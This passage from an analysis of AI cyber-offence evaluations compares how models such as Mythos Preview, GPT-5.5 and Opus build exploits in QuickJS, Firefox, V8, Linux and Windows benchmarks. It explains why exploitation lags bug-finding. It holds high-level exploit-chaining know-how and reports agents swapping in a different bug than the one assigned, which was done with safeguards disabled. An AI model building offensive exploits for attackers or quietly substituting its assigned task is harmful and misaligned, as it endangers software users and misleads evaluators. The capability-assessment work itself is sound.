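The exploits described so far are hard to compare because each team used a different bug, target and amount of human help. A controlled test gives several models the same bugs under the same conditions and checks the results automatically. The models have little or nothing to discover and get no technical advice during the run, so their scores depend mainly on how well they build exploits. People still choose the bugs, prepare the targets and decide which defences to switch on, and these choices strongly affect the scores.

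### QuickJS, January 2026

In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026), Heelan describes an experiment with QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine. His bug-finding agent, running on Anthropic's Opus 4.5, had found a zero-day in it. He asked agents built on Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to exploit that bug, which had no public exploit.

Heelan set up six scenarios with different defences and goals, such as opening a command line, writing a file or connecting to an outside server. In some, the exploit could not rely on fixed memory positions or on knowing how memory was arranged at the start. Each agent had ten runs of up to 30 million tokens, at about $30 a run for Opus 4.5. Together the agents produced over 40 distinct exploits, usually in less than an hour each. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 four.

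The verifier checked whether QuickJS could do something it normally can't, such as start another program or open a network connection. If the test machine received a connection from a program started through QuickJS, the exploit must have worked.

In the hardest scenario, the agent had to write a given text to a given file. Heelan had removed every function that QuickJS uses to access files. He had also enabled address randomisation, non-executable memory, a protected copy of the return addresses, limits on where the program could jump, and a sandbox that stopped it from opening a shell. GPT-5.2 succeeded by making the program call seven existing functions in a row. The run took just over three hours and 50 million tokens, more than the usual limit, and cost about $50. Heelan ran four agents in parallel, so the total cost was closer to $150.

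Heelan thinks it likely but not proven that models could do the same with the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox, which have about ten times as much code as QuickJS and are at least ten times as complex. He also notes that the exploits used known gaps in how real systems apply their defences, as human exploit developers usually do, rather than defeating any defence in a new, general way.

But the chains were new, since nobody had exploited this bug before. Heelan could not find GPT-5.2's solution to the hardest scenario written down anywhere, although he suspects that some professionals know it. A model can therefore do a lot of exploit building by combining known techniques, even if Duong is right that Mythos Preview does not invent new ones.

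Heelan urged AI companies to use billions of tokens to attack hard targets such as Firefox and the Linux kernel, and to publish how many exploits they produced, even if it was zero. Anthropic published results on both within three months, though its Firefox test left out much of what makes the browser hard to attack.

### From two Firefox exploits to 181

Anthropic had first asked Opus 4.6 to exploit the Firefox bugs it had found. To succeed, a run had to read and write a file on the target system. Anthropic ran the test several hundred times, spending about $4,000, and got two working exploits, which it called crude because they worked only in the test environment. It concluded that the model was much better at finding bugs than at exploiting them, and that finding a bug cost about a tenth as much as exploiting one.

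Anthropic then turned this into a fixed test for Mythos Preview. Carlini and colleagues report 181 working exploits. In 29 more runs, the model controlled the processor's registers, which hold the values the processor is working on, but did not finish an exploit. *Section 3*, a set of notes on the system card that Anthropic published with the model, says the model had five attempts at each of 50 groups of crashes. It therefore succeeded in 72% of its 250 attempts. If "several hundred" means at least 200, Opus 4.6 had succeeded in no more than 1%.

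The difference is too large to be an accident of the set-up, but the count of 181 is less impressive than it sounds. The target was Firefox's JavaScript engine running by itself in a test program that imitated the browser's page-handling process. The browser's sandbox and other outer defences were absent, so an attacker using one of these exploits in the real browser would still have needed a way out of the sandbox. The count is also of successful runs, almost all of which used the same two bugs, whichever crash the model had started from. Mythos Preview was good at picking out the most useful bugs and could exploit them repeatedly, but the test provides little evidence about the other crashes.

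Anthropic's test on 100 known Linux bugs had a harder target and a less controlled design. Mythos Preview chose which 40 bugs to try to exploit and succeeded on more than half of them, or at least 21 of the original 100. It is unclear how many of the 60 rejected bugs were exploitable, so the result doesn't show how often the model can exploit a Linux bug that somebody else picks.

### ExploitBench

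Lee and Brumley tested nine models on 41 bugs in V8, with its inner sandbox and other standard defences turned on. For each bug, the agent received a short description, the patch that fixed it, and several versions of the engine to experiment with, but no input that triggered the bug. Each model had three runs of up to 300 turns per bug, and a bug counts towards a level in the table if at least one run reached that level.

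| Model | Triggered the bug | Primitive inside V8's sandbox | Primitive outside it | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

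Several models that were publicly available in May 2026 triggered more than half of the bugs, but only GPT-5.5 got past V8's sandbox. It used one bug to take control of what the processor executed, and when Lee and Brumley ran it in Codex, OpenAI's agent software, it also used that bug to run its own code. Failed runs did not cluster at the 300-turn limit, so more turns alone would probably not have made most of them succeed.

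The weaker models did best on bugs in V8's handling of WebAssembly, a compact format for running fast code in a browser. The relevant code for these bugs is mostly in one place. The same models did worse on bugs in the compiler that optimises JavaScript while it runs, which require following code through several stages. Mythos Preview succeeded on both types.

In a second set of runs, Lee and Brumley gave the models mild help. Automatic messages told the model to submit something if it had not done so for 50 turns, warned it when three-quarters of its turns were gone, and asked it to continue if it stopped early. With these messages, GPT-5.5 built primitives inside the sandbox for 22 bugs instead of 13. But Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended in technical failures, and Mythos Preview ran its own code on 16 bugs instead of 18. Cheng and colleagues count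 a bug if the model succeeded in either set of runs, which gives Mythos Preview 21.

These messages are more like Suiche's "think harder" than the help the Arizona State expert gave. With them, GPT-5.5 got further on more bugs but came no closer to running its own code. The test did not measure the effect of help from an expert who recognises a dead end or knows which approach to try next.

The results are hard to fake, because the verifier rearranges memory between rounds and doesn't rely on a model's judgement. Lee and Brumley found 429 submissions that contained a fixed memory address, and none received credit for it. Lee and Brumley warn that the score isn't the success rate of real attacks, because an attacker may not know the exact version of the target and has to avoid detection.

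### ExploitGym

Wang and colleagues cover many more bugs, with 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent receives the source code, a description of the bug and an input that triggers it, but not the patch. It has one attempt of up to two hours. In the main test, the configurable defences were off.

To succeed, the agent has to retrieve a secret that it can reach only by running code with privileges it shouldn't have. Another AI agent then reads the record of the run to judge whether the exploit used the intended bug. The researchers checked two such judges against human reviewers on 58 runs. One agreed with them on all 58 and the other on 56.

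| Model | Ordinary programs (520) | V8 (185) | Linux kernel (193) | All (898) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 107 (21%) | 38 (21%) | 12 (6%) | 157 (17%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 (14%) | 27 (15%) | 22 (11%) | 120 (13%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 (7%) | 15 (8%) | 1 (0.5%) | 54 (6%) |
| Opus 4.6 | 12 (2%) | 2 (1%) | 1 (0.5%) | 15 (2%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 (2%) | 2 (1%) | 0 | 12 (1%) |
| Opus 4.7 | 4 (1%) | 3 (2%) | 0 | 7 (1%) |
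| GLM-5.1 | 4 (1%) | 0 | 0 | 4 (0.4%) |

GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on the kernel, which Wang and colleagues consider the hardest of the three targets. Other programs constantly change the kernel's memory, many of the bugs depend on timing, and a crash leaves little information behind.

The percentages understate what the models can do, because many of the bugs cannot be exploited. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) cites an estimate from the test's creators that 60–70% of the bugs let an attacker run code with the defences off. If the figure is 65%, Mythos Preview exploited about 27% of the exploitable bugs.

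The table also leaves out successes with a different bug. Mythos Preview retrieved the secret this way in 69 tasks and GPT-5.5 in 90. Usually, the agent noticed a more useful flaw near the intended one, but sometimes it gave up on the bug it had been given and searched for another. An attacker wouldn't care which bug worked, and when successes with any bug are counted, the two models are almost level, with 226 for Mythos Preview and 210 for GPT-5.5.

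Opus 4.7 scored below the older Opus 4.6 because it often decided early that a bug was unexploitable and stopped. Extra time helped only some models. With six hours per task, Opus 4.6 made almost all its progress in the first 30 minutes, whereas Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours.

These scores also come from models with their safeguards switched off. When the researchers restored OpenAI's default filters and used the ordinary prompt, the filters blocked all of GPT-5.5's attempts.

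### Did the agents get a second chance?

Most of these successes disappeared once the defences were on, but the effect differed by target:

| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 107 to 25 | 38 to 17 | 12 to 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 to 10 | 27 to 3 | 22 to 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 to 2 | 15 to 0 | 1 to 1 |

The other four models had no successes left.

The meaning of this drop depends on whether the researchers let the agents try again or only reran their old exploits. An exploit written for an undefended program will often fail on a defended one, so a failed rerun would be weak evidence that the model couldn't have written a different exploit.

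The agents almost certainly attempted the tasks again against the defences, rather than having their old exploits replayed. Wang and colleagues write that they reran the tasks and that the agents adapted their strategies to get past the defences, which an old exploit could not do. Their account of GPT-5.4's V8 exploit is less clear, because it lists the steps that the defences blocked, which could describe a replay. They also don't say whether an agent could see its earlier exploit when it tried again.

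The drop is therefore evidence that standard defences make exploit building much harder for these models, but it probably exaggerates the effect. Each agent had only one attempt per task, and even without defences it would have failed some of the solved tasks the second time. Repeating those tasks with the defences off would have measured this, but Wang and colleagues report no such comparison. The two-hour limit may also have been too short for the extra work. Because the researchers retried only the solved tasks, the results leave out any task that a model failed at first but might have solved on a second attempt.

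With V8's sandbox on, Mythos Preview used 18 of 41 bugs (44%) to run its own code in ExploitBench, but only 17 of 185 (9%) in ExploitGym. ExploitBench uses bugs that are known or strongly suspected to allow code execution, provides the patch, and allows three attempts. Neither percentage estimates the model's chance of exploiting a typical V8 bug.

### From a patch to an exploit

In June 2026, Xiao and colleagues tested how well models turn patches into attacks, using 18 patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine. The model received the source code changes, the name of the affected component, Mozilla's severity rating, and copies of the engine from before and after the fix. It had to work out what the bug was and how to trigger it.

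Six models each had three attempts at each patch, with three million tokens per attempt. They first had to produce an input that crashed the old version but not the new one. Opus 4.5 managed this for 2 of the 18 patches, Opus 4.8 for 11 and Mythos Preview for 14. The researchers then gave each model three attempts to turn each crash into an exploit. The exploit had to read a random secret from a file that JavaScript can't normally reach, and again work only on the old version.

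Mythos Preview built 8 exploits, Opus 4.8 built 2, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 built 1 each. Opus 4.8 wasn't far behind Mythos Preview at triggering crashes, with 11 compared with 14, but it turned far fewer of them into exploits. These counts are too small for the exact rates to mean much, but on ExploitBench the gap between models also widens after the crash.

Mythos Preview finished its first exploit in just under an hour and its eighth after roughly 12 hours. These times are based on the fastest attempt at each patch, so they apply to an attacker who starts on all 18 patches at once and can make several attempts at each. Even so, 12 hours is short compared with the median of 19 days between a fix becoming public in Firefox's source code and users receiving it. As in the earlier Firefox test, the target was the engine without the rest of the browser.

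The Windows test was more demanding. It used 21 kernel bugs from January and February 2026, after every tested model's training data ended. Microsoft doesn't publish the source code, so the model received the compiled programs from before and after the fix, a decompiled version of the old one, a list of changed functions, and Microsoft's short public description. It worked from a low-privilege account on a Windows Server 2025 virtual machine and again had three attempts.

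To check an exploit, the verifier rebuilt it, ran it on a fresh machine, and tested whether the account had gained full control of the system. A language model also read the transcript for signs of cheating.

Mythos Preview crashed the kernel with 18 of the 21 bugs, within six hours and for about $2,200. Opus 4.8 crashed it with 15, and Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 with 13 each. Only Mythos Preview went on to build exploits that gave full control. It built them from 8 of the bugs, at a total cost of $15,700, or about $2,000 each.

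Opus 4.8 came close to full control in several attempts. It could read and write kernel memory and had found a leak that revealed the kernel's location, but it failed to combine them. Kimi K3 also got stuck after obtaining its exploit primitives in Calif's challenge.

Microsoft had rated exploitation of 14 of the 21 bugs as unlikely or less likely. Xiao and colleagues point out that Mythos Preview produced a proof of concept for 13 of those, and suggest that the ratings may need to change. But as far as their account shows, most of these proofs of concept only caused crashes. The one full exploit they mention from this group is better evidence against the ratings than the other 12 proofs of concept.

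They also conclude that a lone operator could now turn a month of patches into exploits in an afternoon, "with no specialized expertise". An afternoon is optimistic, because the eighth Firefox exploit took 12 hours. The test also depended on specialists to prepare the targets, the reverse-engineering tools and the verifier. But once that setup exists, a less skilled person might be able to reuse it for the next month's patches.

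### How far ahead Mythos Preview was

Much of the evidence on Mythos Preview comes from Anthropic's publications, so outside comparisons are useful. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into an index. Most of the tests measure exploit building. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5 months.

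Some earlier comparisons had found little difference between the two models. Epoch AI explains that some of them used an early version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners in April, and that others used tests on which both models already scored near the maximum. Much of Mythos Preview's lead in the index comes from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, simulated network attacks and a test on smart contracts, so the index is more a summary of these results than independent confirmation of them.

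Smart contracts are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. Cheng and colleagues tested models on 12 contracts that attackers had robbed in 2026. Each model had eight attempts to find a flaw in a contract and steal its funds in a simulation. Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12 and took about $35 million, roughly $15 million more than the next model. This test doesn't isolate exploit building, because the model also has to find the flaw. The dollar total can depend heavily on the one or two contracts that held the most money.

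Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding bugs. Public records of serious vulnerabilities at 21 organisations were 262% above their 2025 level in May 2026, soon after Anthropic released the model to partners. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits to the search, and older models might have found many of the same bugs with that much money. The exploit-building tests mostly avoid this problem because every model gets the same limits on attempts and on time, turns or tokens.

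### Newer models and better agents

Other models soon reached similar scores. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.5% on ExploitBench, compared with 74.2% for Mythos Preview and 78% for its successor, Mythos 5, according to the security company Penligent. These percentages are probably the average share of the 16 capabilities that each model reached. They can't be the share of bugs on which a model ran its own code, because Mythos Preview did that on about half of them at most. Penligent describes GPT-5.6 as broadly available, unlike the Mythos models, but the scores don't measure how much exploit work OpenAI's filters let an ordinary customer do.

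Scores on ExploitGym rose too. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DoGNAVY-Exploit*, list results for a version with 869 tasks and a six-hour limit:

| Model | Tasks solved out of 869 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 293 (34%) |
| Mythos 5 | 247 (28%) |
| GLM-5.3 | 130 (15%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 129 (15%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 61 (7%) |
| GLM-5.2 | 39 (4%) |

GLM-5.3, whose weights anyone can download, matched GPT-5.5. Its predecessor GLM-5.1 had solved only 4 tasks in May, although it had just two hours for each. The list doesn't include GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI designated Critical in September, so it doesn't show how well the strongest systems of late 2026 perform.

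The DoGNAVY team, from several Chinese research institutions and the security company DARKNAVY, wanted better results from the open GLM models. Its system divides exploit building into understanding the bug, finding primitives and combining them. At each stage, one agent proposes up to three routes, other agents try them in parallel, and a controller accepts progress only if running the program confirms it. The agents share a record of what has worked and failed. They also receive advice written by security experts and chosen for the current stage.

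The system solved 157 of 485 ExploitGym tasks (32%) with GLM-5.3 and 79 of 225 (35%) with GLM-5.2. The team's security experts chose these tasks, so the success rates can't be compared with results for the full set. For example, GLM-5.3 solved 17 of 25 kernel tasks, but the full set contains far more than 25.

The number of solved tasks is more informative. GLM-5.3 had solved only 130 of the full 869 tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's general agent software, so the new system solved more tasks even though it attempted fewer. The new system had eight hours per task instead of six and could run several agents at once, but it cost only about $21 per task, compared with $35 for GPT-5.5.

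The researchers removed one part of the system at a time and tested it on 40 tasks with GLM-5.3:

| System | Tasks solved out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Complete | 30 |
| Without shared memory | 28 |
| Without expert advice | 24 |
| Without separate stages | 24 |
| Without parallel attempts | 18 |

Removing the expert advice also increased token use by 86%, because the agents spent more time on approaches that could not work. A difference of six tasks in one set of runs could be partly luck, but the result fits the Arizona State account, in which the agent learned that a technique was unsuitable only by trying it.

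Nobody helped the DoGNAVY agents during a task, but people had already written down some of the advice an expert would have given them. Written advice takes almost no effort to reuse, whereas an expert has to spend time on every new bug.

### What the results amount to

No test here measured a complete attack that starts from a web page and escapes the browser's sandbox. Anthropic separately claims that Mythos Preview reached that level with a four-bug browser exploit, but this claim doesn't come from a test with a known number of attempts.

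ExploitGym's kernel tasks come fairly close. The agent starts in a restricted process and has to escape by taking control of the kernel. But it can already run its own programs in that process, and an attacker starting from a web page would first need another exploit to do that. Even a full success in ExploitBench leaves the attacker inside the browser's outer sandbox. In the QuickJS experiment, GPT-5.2 achieved its goal within the sandbox's limits and did not have to escape it.

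| Level | What the attacker has gained | Results that reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | Evidence that outside input reaches the bug | Mythos Preview: 14 of 18 Firefox patches and 18 of 21 Windows patches. Opus 4.8: 11 and 15 |
| Primitive | Some control over memory | ExploitBench, inside V8's sandbox: Mythos Preview 35 of 41, Gemini 3.1 Pro 16, GPT-5.5 13. Opus 4.8 also reached this level in the Windows kernel |
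| Code execution in one process | Control of one program, but not of the machine | QuickJS: GPT-5.2 in all six scenarios. Mythos Preview: 181 of 250 Firefox runs, 8 of 18 Firefox patches, and 18 of 41 V8 bugs in ExploitBench |
| Control of the operating system, starting from a local program | The whole machine, if the attacker can already run programs on it | Mythos Preview: 8 of 21 Windows patches, and more than half of the 40 Linux bugs it chose. ExploitGym's kernel tasks with defences on: GPT-5.5 8, Mythos Preview 3 |
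| Full chain through a browser's sandbox | Access to the user's machine from a web page | None of these tests measured it |

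## Explanations for the gap between finding bugs and building chains

In most of these tests, models triggered far more bugs than they exploited. Models may fail to build an exploit because a chain has many steps, because they lack something experts know, or because they haven't searched for long enough. The gap may also have little to do with ability, because nobody asked for an exploit or a safeguard prevented one. The reason matters because more attempts can overcome bad luck but won't necessarily supply an idea the model lacks.

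### How failures multiply

A chain works only if every step works. If success at one step doesn't affect the odds at the next, the chance of completing the chain is the product of the chances for each step. Suppose a chain has five steps, and a model succeeds at four of them 90% of the time and at the other 2% of the time:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.02 ≈ 0.013

The model completes the chain in about 1.3% of runs. If a person supplies the hard step, one of the five, the chance rises to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%, which is fifty times higher. To an observer, this would look a lot like the Arizona State exploit, in which an expert got the agent past one obstacle.

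But the model could also try again. The chance that at least one of 100 independent runs succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.013)^100, or about 73%. About 81 runs would match the person's 66%. At $30 a run, the price Heelan paid for Opus 4.5 on QuickJS, those 81 runs would cost around $2,400, so the decision to involve an expert would depend mostly on price.

This assumes that the model has a 2% chance of getting past the hard step in every run. The 2% could instead be an average over bugs, if the model always knows what to do for one bug in 50 and never does for the rest. A single run on a random bug would succeed just as often, but retries would be almost useless, because for most bugs the model would lack the necessary idea in every run.

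| Invented case | One run | 100 runs on the same bug |
|---|---|---|
| The hard step works 2% of the time, whatever the bug | 1.3% | 73% |
| The hard step always works for 2% of bugs and never for the others | 1.3% | 2% |
| The model never has the idea | 0% | 0% |
| A person supplies the idea | 66% | Almost 100% |

Test results suggest that some steps are much harder than others, though the hardest step varies by model. On ExploitBench, Lee and Brumley found that the stronger public models tended to get stuck at V8's sandbox, while the weakest tended to get stuck a stage earlier, between triggering the bug and building any primitive. Mythos Preview had no comparable weak point.

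The steps aren't always independent, though. *AgentXploit* (2026) reports tests of a system that attacks flaws in the software around AI agents. The system found the flaw in 71.8% of 72 tasks, and exploited 88.0% when the researchers described the flaw to it. If the two steps were independent, it would complete both in about 63% of tasks, which is fairly close to the 59.3% it achieved. For the 13 tasks with an indirect attack path, the same calculation gives 42%, but the system completed 59%. That difference is only about two tasks and could be chance, but it would also arise if the flaws that are easiest to find are also the easiest to exploit.

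Exploiting a known flaw was easier than finding one in these tasks, so the usual gap does not always appear. The gap may depend on the

 target being something like a browser or kernel, where an attacker has to get past several defences after finding the bug.

### Telling bad luck from a missing idea

Running the same model many times on each bug can distinguish the first two explanations in the table. If failures are mostly bad luck, the model will eventually succeed on many different bugs. If they come from a missing idea, it will do well on some bugs and fail every time on others.

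Ruling out a small chance of success takes many runs. A model that succeeds in 1.3% of runs would still have about a one-in-four chance of failing 100 times in a row, and researchers would need about 230 straight failures to rule out that success rate with 95% confidence. Starting each run just before the hard step would take less compute, as would giving the model only the missing idea and seeing whether it can finish. The Arizona State expert effectively gave a model the missing idea, but only once.

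Xiao and colleagues ran three models 50 times on each of their 18 Firefox patches. Mythos Preview produced a crash in all 50 runs for seven patches, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 did so for only one patch each. A model's chance of success therefore depends heavily on the bug, and its average over all bugs is a poor guide to its chance on any particular one. This experiment tested only whether the models could produce a crash. For the step from crash to exploit, each model had only three attempts per bug.

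ExploitBench has some evidence on the later steps. For bugs that Mythos Preview was able to use to run its own code, it typically succeeded in two of its three runs, so luck still mattered. Opus 4.7 built a primitive inside V8's sandbox in 24 runs but never escaped the sandbox. Lee and Brumley think such failures reflect a limit in how the models reason, not a shortage of turns.

That may be right, but 24 failures don't show that a step is impossible. A model with a 12% chance of succeeding on each try would fail 24 times in a row about one time in 20. In the second set of runs, with automatic reminders to keep going, Opus 4.7 did get outside the sandbox with one bug, so its chance was small but not zero.

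*CyberBinGym* (2026) tests agents that start from patches to compiled programs, and it includes three runs on each of 20 tasks. Repeating a task often let the agent find a vulnerability it had missed, but exploitation remained the bottleneck, and extra runs helped less on tasks that stayed difficult. Chance alone can produce diminishing returns, so they don't by themselves show that the agent is missing an idea. If every task had a 50% chance of success on each run, the share solved after one, two and three independent runs would be 50%, 75% and 88%.

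Fujiwara, Nishizaka and Sugiyama (2026) provide more informative evidence in *Where Do LLM Agents Fail in Binary Exploitation?* They tested agents on 28 puzzles from hacking contests, in which contestants exploit a planted bug to retrieve hidden text. All the contests took place after the models' training data ended. Two specialists read the logs of each failed run and identified the last stage the agent had completed.

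| Stage reached | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Found the bug | 27 of 28 | 26 of 28 |
| Found where the program was in memory | 15 | 18 |
| Solved the puzzle | 11 | 16 |

The agents often tried to go straight from the bug to the final goal, although they still needed an address that randomisation had hidden. They then had to redesign the whole exploit. In other puzzles, triggering the bug also damaged the program's record of which memory was free, which made later steps fail. In one such case, Opus 4.6 didn't identify the cause and kept trying the same approach, so its retries were far from independent.

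The researchers then gave each agent the logs of its own failed attempts at eight of the hardest puzzles. Success per attempt rose from 2% to 26%, without any ideas from a person. The test was small, and some of the improvement might have come from luck because the researchers chose puzzles that the agents had failed, but luck alone probably wouldn't produce a gain this large. Doubling the time limit also helped, raising Opus 4.6 from 11 solved puzzles to 16 and GPT-5.3 from 16 to 23, though the hardest ones remained unsolved.

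There are other ways to make attempts less alike. In *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, Ptacek (2026) describes how Carlini started each bug-finding run from a different source file, so the model took a different route through the program. Using another model may also help. In the ExploitGym tests, Wang and colleagues found 56 tasks that only Mythos Preview solved and 26 that only GPT-5.5 solved. Each model had one attempt per task, so some of this difference is luck, but the two models probably also have different weaknesses.

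### What experts know

Another explanation is that experts know things that models haven't learned. Bajaj and colleagues found that a trained person could rule out unsuitable techniques before trying them, and Calif thinks human expertise matters most with new defences. Both observations make sense if models learn mainly from published work. *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal* attributes agents' skill to the many contest write-ups, research papers and conference talks they have learned from, but few of these exist for a new defence.

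If this explanation is right, models should do better when the method is well documented. The weaker models in ExploitBench did best on WebAssembly bugs, for which Lee and Brumley describe the route from bug to primitive as short and documented. But the code involved is also mostly in one place, which makes these bugs easier to understand even without documentation. The DoGNAVY experiment is somewhat better evidence, because its agents solved fewer tasks when the researchers removed the experts' written advice.

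Ptacek discussed his predictions with several experienced researchers. The one he considers the smartest agreed that agents would produce working zero-days for almost everything, but expected these to be variations on well-documented themes. Many exploit techniques aren't documented, and it was unclear whether agents could work them out for themselves.

Ptacek accepts that this leaves room for people at the very highest level, but he argues that most exploit development isn't new science. Exploit developers once learned in great detail how font software arranges its memory, because browsers use fonts and the code was useful to attackers. This knowledge was valuable but arbitrary, and a model trained on vast amounts of source code already contains a lot of it. Ptacek expects models to contain information about how different parts of the Linux kernel connect, for example.

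The Arizona State exploit is a counterexample to the more optimistic version of this argument. Opus 4.6 had probably learned about both kernel features involved, but it's possible to know how both work without seeing that one could solve a problem with the other.

There is also evidence that models know more than they can use. eSecurity Planet's *BSides 2026* (2026) describes research that examined each step of models' attacks and found that models often identified the right vulnerability and technique, or even the CVE number, but still failed to carry out the attack. Giving the models more to read would not have helped much in those cases.

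*Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) sorts failures on tasks where the agent received no input that triggers the bug. Most often, the agent's program ran without reaching the vulnerable code, or the agent stopped early. Fewer failures involved triggering the bug without gaining the required primitive, although one run could count in several categories. An agent that can't reach the bug fails well before it needs a clever exploit technique, though an expert might still help by debugging its program.

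Experts save time by ruling out approaches in advance, but they can also rule out ones that would work. Lee had dismissed one plan as too complex, and Mythos Preview later carried it out. Lee and Brumley mention other cases in which the model achieved much more with a bug than experienced researchers had expected.

One way to test the knowledge explanation would be to take an agent that had failed to exploit a pair of bugs, show it an expert's write-up of how to exploit them, and then give it a different pair, since it could simply copy the solution for the original bugs. Calif's unpublished report on its M5 exploit would be an ideal write-up. If the agent succeeded on the new pair, it had probably lacked the technique. If it still failed, carrying out the technique was probably the harder part.

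### Exploit building as a search

Heelan's explanation of what models need puts less weight on human knowledge. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, he argues that the number of tokens a state or criminal group can afford will soon limit its attacks more than the number of hackers it employs. He gives two requirements for a task to work this way:

1. An agent can search for a solution without human help. It needs a suitable environment and tools, and must be able to learn enough from each result that spending more tokens explores more of the possibilities.
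2. The agent can check its solution accurately and quickly, again without a person.

A third property that makes the search easier is that the agent can do all of it offline and use the solution only when it is ready. Heelan considers exploit development ideal for this reason. An attacker can build a copy of the target and let the agent fail as often as necessary, and a working exploit is easy to recognise because it does something the program shouldn't allow. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) similarly emphasises that exploits are hard to construct but usually easy to check, with an unambiguous result.

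In the QuickJS experiment, Heelan could keep solving harder tasks by spending more on tokens, until his budget became the limit. ExploitBench allows a rough comparison with the cost of paying people. Mythos Preview's runs cost an average of $204 each, or about $25,000 for all 123. It exploited 18 bugs to run its own code, so the total comes to about $1,400 for each of those bugs. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for such a bug. The bounty isn't a measure of labour costs, and the $1,400 leaves out the work of preparing the test, but the cost of tokens can clearly be competitive with the cost of skilled people.

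The main weakness of Heelan's argument is its first requirement. More tokens help only if the model is good enough to make progress with them. In ExploitGym, Opus 4.6 gained almost nothing after the first half hour, whereas Mythos Preview kept solving new tasks. Heelan recognises that a model needs some minimum ability, but there is no obvious way to tell in advance whether a model is good enough for a particular target.

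Even a perfectly accurate verifier can be a problem if it recognises only a finished exploit, because the agent can't tell from its output which of five steps went wrong. In the invented example, an agent that has to restart the whole chain needs about 76 runs on average. If it can confirm each step and keep its progress, it needs an average of 50 tries at the hard step and very few at the others.

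Ptacek describes several layers of sandboxes and similar barriers as "an iterated version of the same problem" for an agent, and predicted in March 2026 that full browser chains would come soon. But each added layer raises the overall chance of failure unless the agent can get past one layer, confirm that it has done so, and work on the next from there. A friend of Ptacek's at a large software company expected layered defences to keep exploits difficult even after bugs became easy to find.

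Some environments also make each attempt slow or its result hard to interpret. Bajaj and colleagues note that testing firmware on physical devices is slow and that few devices may be available. In a kernel, a correct exploit can fail by chance. The Kimi K3 agent estimated that only about one restart in 20 would produce the conditions it needed.

If each restart and test took five minutes, the agent would get a useful test about every 100 minutes, or 14 a day. An agent attacking a small program could run thousands of ten-second tests in a day. The kernel agent also can't distinguish failures caused by a bad plan from those caused by an unlucky restart, so it may abandon a good plan. Wang and colleagues add that small changes in a kernel's version or settings can require a different exploit, so one that works on a copy may not work on the real target.

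Heelan is more cautious about the rest of an attack. Once inside a network, an intruder has to move between machines, avoid detection and steal data. Much of this depends on what the intruder finds there, and one wrong action can end the operation. He suggests watching whether companies succeed in selling agents that run other companies' production systems unattended. Those agents face a similar problem, since an agent that deletes the main database can't learn from the mistake and try again. These difficulties weaken his claim about cyber attacks in general much more than his claim about exploits that attackers can build offline.

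### Reasons other than ability

People who look for bugs to fix them, such as Mozilla's engineers, often have no reason to build an exploit. When somebody publishes hundreds of model-found bugs and one exploit, nobody may have asked the model to exploit most of the others, so the single exploit doesn't mean that the model failed on the rest.

This can't be the whole explanation. Exploits also help defenders decide which bugs to fix first and check whether their mitigations work. Apple also pays up to $2 million for a remote attack on its system that requires no action from the victim. More importantly, most models still fall far short on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, where they are explicitly told to build exploits.

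Safeguards have a large effect on what ordinary customers see. When Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's default filters, the filters stopped the model before it used any tools in 88.2% of cases. In the rest, the agent made an average of 4.4 requests and never got beyond examining the target. Someone who saw only these runs might wrongly conclude that GPT-5.5 can't build exploits.

But the main results come from runs without those filters, so the filters can't explain the gap in those results. Some models still refused tasks because of their training. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks, only about 4% of the 844 it didn't solve.

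Restricted access could also distort the published record. The strongest models are often available only to selected partners, so independent researchers have to use weaker ones. SecurityWeek reported in September 2026 that OpenAI would not make GPT-6 Astra's full cyber capabilities widely available at launch. An accurate account of where a public model needed an expert may therefore describe a limit that a restricted model has already passed. Companies can also publish results from their own restricted models that few outsiders can repeat, which risks overstating what the models can do.

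Models also give up. On ExploitGym, Opus 4.7 spent an average of 14 minutes on each task, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7's early conclusions that bugs were unexploitable may reflect poor judgement or a habit from its training. A model that stops too soon needs persistence, which is much easier to supply than expert knowledge.

### A permanent limit, a temporary lag or a moving boundary

These causes could last for different lengths of time. The gap might be permanent, if language models never learn to do some steps in exploit building reliably. It might be temporary, if models learned to find bugs first and are now catching up on exploits. Or the boundary between what models can and can't exploit might keep moving, as models learn each known technique and developers introduce defences that require new ones.

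| Hypothesis | Newer models against existing defences | After a new kind of defence appears |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent limit | Some steps still need a person | Some steps still need a person |
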